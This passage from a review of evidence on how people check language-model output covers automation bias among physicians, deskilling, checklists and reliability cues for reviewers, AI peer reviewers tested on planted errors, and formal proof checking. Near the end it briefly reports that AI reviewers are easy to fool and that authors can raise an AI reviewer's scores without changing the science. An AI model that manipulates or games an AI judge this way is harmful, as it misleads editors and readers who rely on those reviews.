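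People can follow a model's wrong answer even after identifying the right one themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which residents (physicians still training in a specialty) read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they identified the right BI-RADS category, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow the model. Testing only whether they could classify the images would not have revealed this problem.

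Familiarity with AI isn't a reliable safeguard either. An older viewpoint article, *ChatGPT in Medical Education*, argues that young doctors may be more prone to automation bias because they are comfortable with technology but less sure of their own skills. The Greek teachers partly fit this description, since the AI label had a clear effect only on those who were younger or more confident with technology. The technology specialists at IG were good at using AI tools but still couldn't judge marketing text. Training isn't always enough, as wrong advice still misled the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

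Knowing about a specific failure, such as invented references, may be more useful than general familiarity. This knowledge takes minutes to pass on and doesn't depend on seniority. But it helps only with errors people know to expect, and it won't help a newcomer tell whether a summary has left out the most important paper.

### Losing skills, or never acquiring them

The comparisons above concern what people know before they use a model, but using one might also change how much they know. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, distinguish deskilling, in which experienced physicians lose abilities, from "never-skilling", in which beginners fail to develop them. For example, a student who always asks a model for the possible causes of sudden breathlessness may never learn to tell heart problems from lung problems.

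The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

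That would be a serious loss in a very short time, but AI may not have caused it. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so the patients or the season could explain part of the change. The endoscopists may also have kept their skill but looked less carefully once they were used to having help. A tool that highlights growths on a screen is also very different from a language model that writes a literature review.

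The endoscopists had learned their skill before the AI arrived, so the study could not test for never-skilling. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trainees who relied more on AI scored lower on critical thinking, but weaker students may rely on AI more because they find the work harder. Surveys of how many students use AI are no better as evidence, and *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* warns against treating them as proof of dependence or impaired reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 studies and found them too different to combine. Many were exploratory or only described how people used the models.

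Some experiments suggest that AI can help people learn. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 randomised trial in which medical students with an AI-driven learning platform scored 84.5 on average, compared with 81.7 for the others, and also read more of the literature. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject alone with either a language model or traditional resources, and those with the model performed better on average. Neither result shows whether the learners became better at catching a model's mistakes.

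The effect of a model on beginners may depend largely on how they use it. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) contrast two studies in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*. Students in one actively worked through cases with AI under supervision, while in the other, a more artificial study, even expert-verified answers brought no benefit. They warn that fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge. A research student who asks a model for a summary can skip reading the papers, but one who drafts the summary and then asks the model to criticise it still has to read them.

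If never-skilling is real, it could take years to show, because most of the senior people who now check models' work learned their subjects without using a model. The first plant operators in Bainbridge's account had similarly learned their jobs without automation.

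## Trials of checklists, warnings and other aids for reviewers

Neither experience nor general training reliably stops people from accepting a model's errors, so researchers have also tried giving reviewers help with each output. In the most encouraging trial, posted in June 2026, physicians did better when they saw ratings of how reliable a model's advice was. Simpler aids did not help non-experts overall in tests. Studies of peer reviewers, who check papers written by people, suggest that a checklist helps most when reviewers must answer each item, but they then also raise more false alarms.

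The aids address different causes of missed errors.

| Aid | Problem it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List of what to check | Reviewers don't think of the right check | A question about whether each citation's identifier is correct |
| Committing to an answer first | The model's answer narrows the reviewer's thinking | A physician writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's |
| Signal of reliability | Checking everything takes too long | A red light beside doubtful advice |
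| Arguments for and against | A fluent case for one answer hides the alternatives | The model argues for each of two diagnoses |

### Warnings about doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial run from Lahore, Pakistan, in which 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases. They could consult pre-generated recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors serious enough to matter for the patient. All the physicians had training in using language models, but such training had not prevented over-reliance in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

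One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case
- a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light

The rating was the average confidence of three models, listed in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the rating was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90% and the three models' confidence levels were 95%, 90% and 80%, the rating would be about 88% and the light would be red.

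Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same research group, planted errors had lowered a similar score by 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores as much in this trial, the cues offset about half of the drop. This estimate is rough because the trials used different models and physicians, and the confidence interval runs from a tenth of the drop to nearly all of it.

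The trial cannot show which cue worked, because every physician in the second group saw both. The traffic light may have helped them decide which recommendations to doubt, or the accuracy figure may have made them check everything more carefully. The number beside the light might also have been enough without the colour. Testing each cue separately would require at least two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the rating.

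It also matters what the cues did when the advice was correct. The abstract gives one difference for all six cases, which is compatible with quite different effects on the two halves:

| Assumed effect on the three cases with correct advice | Implied effect on the three cases with planted errors |
|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 20.2 points higher |
| None | 15.2 points higher |
| 5 points higher | 10.2 points higher |

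The cues in the first row would raise the average score only if more than about 20% of recommendations were wrong. In the trial, half were wrong. The cues could plausibly lower scores on correct advice, because a correct recommendation got a green light only if all three models were completely confident in it. The registration lists a comparison of the different signals as a secondary aim, and its results could help show whether this happened.

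Planted errors may also have made the ratings look more useful than they would be in practice. A good model can often detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted, but when ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, other models may make the same one and rate the advice highly. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also generated the advice.

### Committing to an answer first

Physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI. The effect was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. Making people commit to an answer before they see the model's should therefore reduce over-reliance.

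There is some older evidence that well-designed interfaces can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues among the studies that found this. The experiment tested ways of making people think before they relied on an AI's advice, though the AI was not a language model. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, and people will probably skip a step they dislike if they can.

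Committing to an answer first doesn't ensure that people keep a right one. The physicians in the CORA experiment had all chosen an answer alone, but they still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), non-experts estimated which of two answers was right, saw the model's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any of the model's claims may have increased people's confidence in its conclusion. Everyone in the study committed first, so it can't show whether people would have deferred even more if they hadn't.

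Committing to a diagnosis first could also make good advice less useful, since a physician who has settled on one may resist right suggestions as well as wrong ones. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little benefit afterwards. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, however, AI also helped physicians who had already formed an opinion.

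It is harder to commit to an answer before seeing the model's when the output is a long text, because few people would write their own literature summary just to check a model's. They could instead spend two minutes, before reading the summary, listing the papers and findings they expect it to include. This might help them notice omissions, as expecting to see a satellite model's main limitation helped the NASA scientist.

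### Arguments for both answers

In their other study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people judge a model's answer better after reading arguments for both sides. The 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They had no particular expertise in these subjects. Every question had two possible answers, and the model's answer was right on three of the four. Both studies used OpenAI models from 2023.

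All participants guessed an answer, questioned the model in a chat, and then answered again. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other group, but the arguments had no significant overall benefit. The model alone would have scored 75%.

The arguments seemed to help participants on the questions that the model got wrong, without clearly hurting their performance on the others. But the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. Telling half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference.

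Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model answered wrongly, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Questioning the model therefore worked for only about a fifth of the 192 wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

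Xu and colleagues tested a simpler aid, which showed people GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, just above the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The aid therefore helped mainly by giving people a right answer to adopt. These participants were not domain experts either.

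Radiologists did worse when the model listed more diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with 101 US radiologists, described earlier, compared three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with a short justification for each, and a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The table shows how often radiologists followed the model's first choice when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

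| Output | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Accuracy compared with no model |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 30.6% | 5.0 points higher (not significant) |
| List of five | 80.0% | 2.5 points higher (not significant) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 30.4% | 12.2 points higher |

GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the 80% may partly reflect errors that were easier to believe. But the choice of format can matter as much as a later warning. A list of five diagnoses looks balanced, and a radiologist may choose the best of them without asking whether the right one is missing.

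Showing the evidence behind a prediction may not help either. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed intensive care patients with an AI warning system that was not a language model. When the system's predictions were most misleading, participants did much worse than without AI. Marking the relevant data on the patient's chart alongside the prediction did not significantly change this result.

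### Lists of what to check

The usefulness of a list depends on its contents. In the study with online research, Recchia and colleagues gave half of the 106 participants lists of questions to look into, which GPT-4 had written about its own answers. For a translation into Lojban, the questions were about the exact meaning of each disputed word. Each participant reviewed 48 answers over several weeks. Participants with the lists were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them.

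The first 67 participants scored significantly lower with the lists (72%) than without them (74%). The other 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 for each correct answer, did about equally well either way. Across both groups, the lists caused some under-reliance without reducing over-reliance, as people using them moved less towards the model's right answers but no less towards its wrong ones. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any model output scored a similar 73%, though the group was too small for a close comparison.

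The lists may have been poor, since experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. An inventory like the one NASA scientists used may do better because it is based on errors that models have already made.

Studies of peer review show how well experts check text in their own field, although the text is written by people rather than language models. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for a medical journal. The 221 who returned a report mentioned two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not help. Reviewers who knew they were in a study did about as well as those who didn't, so knowing that someone is measuring their performance may not help either.

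In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, three papers each, with nine major errors planted in every paper. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of those planted. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

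The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reports that, in what appears to be the same trial, reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors with training and 2.7 without, a difference of about one error for every two papers. ASAPbio, a group that works on scientific publishing, reports that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. This could be because they found more errors or because they judged every paper more harshly. Counting false alarms on sound papers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

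Reminding reviewers what to look for has had even less effect. In *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers*, researchers planned to send reviewers a short explanation of ten items from CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, and then count how many appeared in the published articles. Reports of medical trials often lack these items, which include how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. Cochrane combined two trials of reminder emails, covering 421 manuscripts, and found that the share of items adequately reported rose by only two percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 6).

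This is a demanding test of a checklist, because a reviewer could notice that something was missing but not mention it, or the authors could ignore a request to add it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) similarly found no clear effect of checklists on the quality of the final manuscript, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

Reviewers can do much better if they have to answer a specific question about every item. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested COBPeer, an online tool that breaks important CONSORT items into yes-or-no questions about what a paper reports. The tool also makes reviewers compare the paper's main outcome with the one registered before the trial. After online training, 119 early-career researchers who had never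 reviewed a report of a randomised trial each used it on one manuscript. The study compared the accuracy of their answers with that of the ordinary peer review of the same manuscripts, taking the judgement of experienced systematic reviewers as correct.

| Problem | Measure | Ordinary peer review | Early-career researchers with COBPeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting | Catch rate | 20% | 86% |
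| Incomplete reporting | False alarm rate | 23% | 39% |
| Changed main outcome | Catch rate | 11% | 61% |
| Changed main outcome | False alarm rate | 2% | 23% |

In the first column of results, ordinary reviewers complained about incomplete reporting slightly more often where the reporting was adequate according to the key (23%) than where it was inadequate (20%). Their complaints did not indicate where information was missing. Beginners with the tool could distinguish adequate from inadequate reporting, though they raised many more false alarms.

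The comparison favours the tool, however, because the ordinary reviewers had not been asked to comment on each item and had the rest of the paper to judge. Some may have noticed a gap and thought it unimportant. The early-career researchers also had training, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Chauvin and colleagues propose that junior researchers check the reporting while senior reviewers concentrate on questions that need more expertise.

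Having reviewers answer a question about each item isn't enough if they can answer from an impression. The physicians in the CORA experiment had to rate every cited passage but still accepted many wrong answers. By contrast, most of COBPeer's questions were about whether particular information was on the page.

Professional translation offers a different kind of structured evaluation, in which people mark individual errors. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators assess leading translation systems using a standard error schema, with the whole document in view. The translators' ranking differed substantially from one by crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. But their expertise and the additional context could explain these results as well as the schema could. The study compared rankings, so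 it doesn't show what share of the errors either group caught.

### What a list can cost

Long lists tire reviewers, as the NASA scientists found with their inventory, and tired reviewers may fill in the form without properly checking the text. Shorter lists reduce this problem but leave out more kinds of error.

A checklist that raises more false alarms also creates more work, because someone has to look at each one. Suppose reviewers use such a checklist on 1,000 items, 50 of which have a real problem, and perform as the early-career researchers did on incomplete reporting. They would catch 43 of the 50 problems but also raise about 370 false alarms, more than eight for every real problem they caught. Some of the false alarms in Chauvin and colleagues' study may have been real but minor gaps, because the answer key counted only gaps serious enough to hinder a systematic review, whereas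 the tool flagged an item if any detail was missing.

A list may also draw attention away from errors that are not on it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest this is one reason radiologists followed the lists of five diagnoses so often. They cite research on fault trees (diagrams of the ways something can go wrong), which suggests that when a list names more possibilities, it seems more complete and people are less likely to think of what is missing. A checklist with eight questions about citations and numbers could similarly leave a reviewer satisfied with a summary that overstates its main result.

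Chauvin and colleagues scored only the problems that their tool covered, so they could not measure whether it led reviewers to miss others. Reading the text without the list first, as the NASA scientists did, gives reviewers a chance to notice unlisted errors before the list directs their attention, but it takes longer.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial of an error inventory would compare using the inventory with rereading the same text unaided. The NASA study did not make this comparison.

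The participants could be 120 researchers who work in the same field. Each would receive 12 answers from a current model about papers in that field that none of the participants wrote, along with the papers themselves and internet access. Before the trial, two other specialists would check and correct all the answers. The organisers would then plant one error in each of six of the answers, copying mistakes that current models have made in similar work.

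The inventory would cover four of the six errors, such as a false citation, a wrong number, an omission and an answer to a different question. The other two would be of kinds it does not mention. The team that writes the inventory should not choose the errors, or the test could be too easy. The inventory should also be short, because with eight questions a reviewer would make 96 judgements over the 12 answers, or one about every 38 seconds if the second look lasted an hour.

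The trial would have four steps:

1. Everyone reviews the 12 answers unaided, with up to five minutes for each, and marks anything wrong or missing. They know that some answers contain errors, but not how many.
2. A computer randomly assigns half of the reviewers to the inventory and half to a second unaided look. Both groups can add or withdraw complaints.
3. Both groups again have up to five minutes for each answer, and the software records how long they take.
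4. Judges who don't know which group a reviewer was in decide whether each complaint identifies the planted error. They also decide whether any complaint about a supposedly correct answer has found a genuine mistake that the specialists overlooked.

Reviewers should get credit for a catch only if they identify the planted error. Otherwise, someone who objects to the style of every answer would appear to catch every error. Judges should record complaints about style separately from false alarms.

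The table shows one possible set of final results, with invented numbers. Each group has 60 reviewers.

| Measure | Second unaided look | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the inventory, caught | 108 of 240 (45%) | 156 of 240 (65%) |
| Errors not on the inventory, caught | 54 of 120 (45%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| All errors caught | 162 of 360 (45%) | 198 of 360 (55%) |
| Correct answers marked as wrong | 36 of 360 (10%) | 72 of 360 (20%) |
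| Average time for the second look | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |

A trial of this size would have about an 85% chance of detecting a 15-point rise in the catch rate for errors on the inventory, if reviewers' underlying catch rates had a standard deviation of 12 points. For unlisted errors, the fall from 45% to 35% in the table could easily be due to chance, so measuring such a fall well would require more reviewers or more unlisted errors.

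The inventory group's extra two minutes could also explain part of its success. To test this, a third group of 60 could look again unaided for the full five minutes. If that group caught as many errors as the inventory group, the benefit would come from the extra time rather than the questions.

Half of the answers in this trial contain an error, which is far more than a reviewer would normally see. If only one in 12 answers did, each group would have 60 planted errors, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in catch rates would extend about 18 percentage points in either direction. It would be more practical to run the main trial first and test rare errors in a larger study only if the inventory worked.

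The results still allow a rough estimate of how much work the inventory would add in ordinary use. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the mixture of errors is the same, and reviewers behave as they did in the table. The inventory would catch five more errors than a second unaided look (27.5 compared with 22.5) and raise 95 more false alarms. It would take about 33 more hours of reviewing, plus eight hours to resolve the false alarms at five minutes each. Each additional error caught would therefore take about eight hours of work, which could be worthwhile for drug doses in a treatment guideline but not for the wording of an internal memo.

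## Which checks software can do and which need a person

An inventory would take reviewers less time if software could answer some of its questions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could partly check citation details, page and table numbers, and notation by comparing an answer with digital libraries and the source papers. They think experts would still have to look for missed main points, misread questions, false technical explanations and failures to connect several papers.

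Other studies broadly support this division, with two adjustments. A program can easily confirm that a cited paper exists, but checking whether the paper supports the claim is much harder. Language models have also become fairly good at finding contradictions and faulty reasoning, tasks that might seem to need an expert.

An ordinary program that looks up an identifier or redoes a sum gives the same result every time. A language model can also examine an argument, but it may miss errors or report some that aren't there.

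### Cited evidence for each requirement

Software can help people most when it finds evidence that they can quickly verify. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested this on debt cases in Los Angeles. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded. Court lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases where the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

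They built an assistant with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. For each requirement, it searches the case files and picks out relevant quotes and tables. A program then looks for each quote and table in the original files and discards any it can't find. The model uses the rest to recommend whether to mark the requirement as satisfied, and the user can click through to the cited page.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. The share of requirements judged correctly was 5.3 percentage points higher among students with the assistant, who also took 25.9% less time.

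| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 67 of 89 (75%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
| Satisfied requirements wrongly rejected | About 11% | About 6% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 94% |

The assistant alone would have been right about 93% of the time, so the students may have added little to its accuracy. They rejected most of its wrong recommendations, but students without the assistant did slightly better on the same requirements. This is a milder form of the problem in the experiments where a model's help made people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

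The assistant helped most with facts buried in many pages of evidence. Students made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed. Their accuracy barely improved when they compared the amount requested with the original complaint. They found 17 of 18 inconsistencies instead of 11, but also raised about five more false alarms.

The experiment tested the effect of adding recommendations with citations. It does not show that a checklist helps, because both groups worked through the same list of requirements. The citations may have been more useful than the guideline passages that CORA showed physicians, because one quote can be enough to tell whether a complaint states the date of the last payment.

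### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find errors in papers on their own. It used models to plant errors that undermined a main claim in machine learning papers. The test set had 713 altered papers, each with one planted error, and some papers appeared twice with different errors. The best model, GPT-5, listed the planted error among its top ten suggestions 39.1% of the time and as its first suggestion 9.0% of the time.

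These errors were unusually hard to find. The researchers discarded any error that the model could find again after planting it, along with others that the model judged too easy. Only about 5% of the errors GPT-5 wrote remained in the final set of candidates. The 39.1% therefore measures GPT-5's performance on difficult errors, not the share of ordinary mistakes it would catch.

Four studies from 2026 used newer models and different errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues) planted errors in papers from eight fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun) added one flaw to each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and also tested the team's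 own review system, Skepthical.

| Study | Papers | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| Hamroun | Science and medicine | Best of four models | 60.5% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | Skepthical | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |

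In the older study described earlier, the *BMJ*'s reviewers found only 29% to 33% of planted errors, but the papers and errors were different from those in Hamroun's test, so the results aren't directly comparable. Models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better. The choice of model already makes a large difference, as the worst of the four in Hamroun's test found only 17.0% of the flaws.

Using several models helps because they miss different errors. Together, the systems that Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's preregistration and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer might have asked whether the authors had measured anything else, but none of the systems flagged the omission. This supports having people check for at least some omissions.

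The systems also produce many comments that someone has to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, to find about seven planted errors in each. Some of the other comments may have identified real problems, but nobody checked. Members of the public who used OpenAIReview liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Their most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

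Zubeldia and colleagues checked for false alarms using papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. Across the leading systems, 30% of complaints about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of complaints about general issues such as contradictions. Other language models did much of this marking, and a person checked only one paper to see how they had matched complaints to planted errors.

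A model's overall verdict on a paper may be even less useful to an editor than its individual comments. Hamroun's models also reviewed the 200 articles without planted flaws. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them. Another did so for all 200, so its recommendations can't help an editor choose between papers.

### Software also needs instructions to check

The NASA scientists could have looked up the citations, but most did so only when the inventory prompted them to. Zubeldia and colleagues found a similar pattern with Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs and download papers. When they asked it only for a referee report, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without running any code. When they gave it detailed instructions on what to check, it wrote and ran 21 longer scripts across those papers. The share of planted errors it found rose from 28.8% to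 61.0% with the same model and tools.

A one-sentence instruction can help models find more errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) told two older models to verify a paper's contents, and the share of planted errors they found rose from 12.1% to 22.2%, which still left most undetected.

Instructions don't guarantee that a model will carry out every check. Claude Code never downloaded the cited papers, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical has a separate step that fetches each cited paper and gives it to a model to compare with the claim that cites it. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors, compared with 26.7% for the next best system.

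In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3%, no better than several systems that didn't have to fetch the papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned that literature better, so reading the cited papers added less. This suggests that fetching sources matters most for unfamiliar or specialised subjects, where a human reader is also least likely to notice a mistake.

The papers in these citation errors existed, but the text reported a wrong value, credited them with the wrong method or reversed their conclusion. Skepthical missed about half of these errors. A program can do most of the work of confirming that a reference exists, but a person should read the cited passage when an important claim depends on it.

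### Grading a long answer against a rubric

Breaking a long text into separate questions makes it easier for software to assess. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertLongBench*, did this for 11 professional tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. Their method, CLEAR, works as follows:

1. Experts write or approve a rubric. The one for legal summaries has 26 items, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy sought.
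2. The researchers obtain a reference answer written by a person.
3. GPT-4o extracts what the reference contains on each item, or records that it contains nothing.
4. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same for the answer being graded.
5. GPT-4o compares the two entries for each item. It decides whether the reference contains everything in the answer's entry, and whether the answer contains everything in the reference's entry.
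6. The share of items that pass the first comparison is the precision, and the share that pass the second is the recall. The final score, called F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference gives the remedy sought as "an injunction and damages", but the answer mentions only damages. The item counts towards precision because the answer contains nothing wrong, but not towards recall because the injunction is missing. An answer with 60% precision and 30% recall would have an F1 score of 40%.

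The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged only 26.8%. All the models are now old, so the low scores matter less than how the answers failed. The answers addressed more than 67% of the rubric's items, but much of the content was wrong. A reviewer who only checked whether a summary gives the remedy sought would pass many bad answers. The reviewer should also ask whether the remedy is right and where the case file shows it.

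CLEAR is better suited to choosing a model in advance than to checking a new answer, because it needs a reference answer. Someone who already has an expert's summary of a case has little need for one from a model. The rubrics also take time to write. Experts spent more than ten hours on the one for legal summaries.

GPT-4o's comparisons closely agreed with those of another model. This shows that the grading is fairly consistent, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

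### When AI judges and experts disagree

Models are less reliable at judging whether work is valuable. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, newer models scored near or below chance.

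A rubric may not solve this problem, because a model can score analysis highly for looking careful. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, compared two ways of having a model analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other used a series of structured prompts to bring out hidden assumptions, look for missing information and challenge the conclusions.

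AI judges from three model families preferred the structured analyses. Of four experts who didn't know which method had produced which analysis, two preferred the simpler version because it was more concrete and factual, one preferred the structured version for its deeper reasoning, and one saw no real difference.

The AI judges gave the structured analyses the most credit for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simpler version found these assumptions obvious. With only four experts, the study can't show what most specialists would prefer. It does show a problem with using a model's approval in place of an expert's, since a model can rate an analysis as insightful for spelling out what everyone in the field already knows.

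*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), an article in *Science News*, reported that AI reviewers can also be misled. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that authors could raise an AI reviewer's scores without changing the science. A specific complaint from an AI reviewer is safer to use than a score, because a person can check it against the relevant passage.

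King and Worthington (2026), however, found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of articles were better on every measure in the study than reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged unusually good. But a review can be more useful overall than an expert's and still miss an error the expert would catch, so the finding is a stronger argument for adding AI reviews than for removing human ones.

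### Proofs that a computer can check

The strictest structured check applies to mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, basic assumptions and earlier results, regardless of how fluently the proof is written.

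If Lean's kernel works correctly, a reviewer can know without reading the proof that the theorem follows from the proof's assumptions, but still needs to check what those assumptions are. An author can add new assumptions or leave a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", but Lean can list both.

Lean can't confirm that a formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a customer withdraw more money than they have. A model might write this as a theorem that the balance never falls below zero, and define the balance as a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). But when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The theorem would then be true whatever the software did, and Lean would accept the proof even if a customer with £2 could withdraw £3.

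A theorem can also be true because its conditions are impossible to meet. For example, anything is true of every whole number that is both even and odd, because there are no such numbers.

Someone who understands both the subject and Lean's definitions therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are often much shorter than the proof. Trying a simple case can help, such as a withdrawal larger than the balance. This division of work is very good for long proofs, but few claims in a literature summary can be written as theorems. Lean could not check whether a clinical trial took place or whether its patients resembled the reader's.

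### Six claims in one answer

In this invented example of how software and a person could divide the checks, a researcher asks a model whether short afternoon naps improve memory in healthy people over 65. The model bases its answer on one trial and makes six claims.

| Claim | Who checks it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial appeared in a particular journal in 2021, with a particular identifier. | Software | A program can look up the identifier and compare the title, authors, journal and year. |
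| 2. People who napped went from remembering 40 words to remembering 46, an increase of 15%. | Software | A program can find the numbers in the results table and redo the calculation. |
| 3. They improved more than people who stayed awake. | Reader | The reader can compare the two groups in the paper. |
| 4. The trial studied the kind of people the researcher asked about. | Reader | The researcher knows best whom the question was about. |
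| 5. Naps helped because they increased deep sleep. | Specialist | Someone has to judge whether the trial could show this cause. |
| 6. Other research points the same way. | Specialist | Someone who knows the field is more likely to notice a missing study. |

The software checks should run first. If the identifier belongs to a different paper and no database lists the trial, nobody needs to check the other claims until the researcher has found a real source.

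Passing the software's checks doesn't answer the reader's questions. The numbers in claim 2 could be correct, but the paper might show that people who stayed awake went from 40 words to 47, which would make claim 3 false. The participants might also have been over 65 but had mild memory problems, in which case the answer could describe the trial accurately without answering the question about healthy people.

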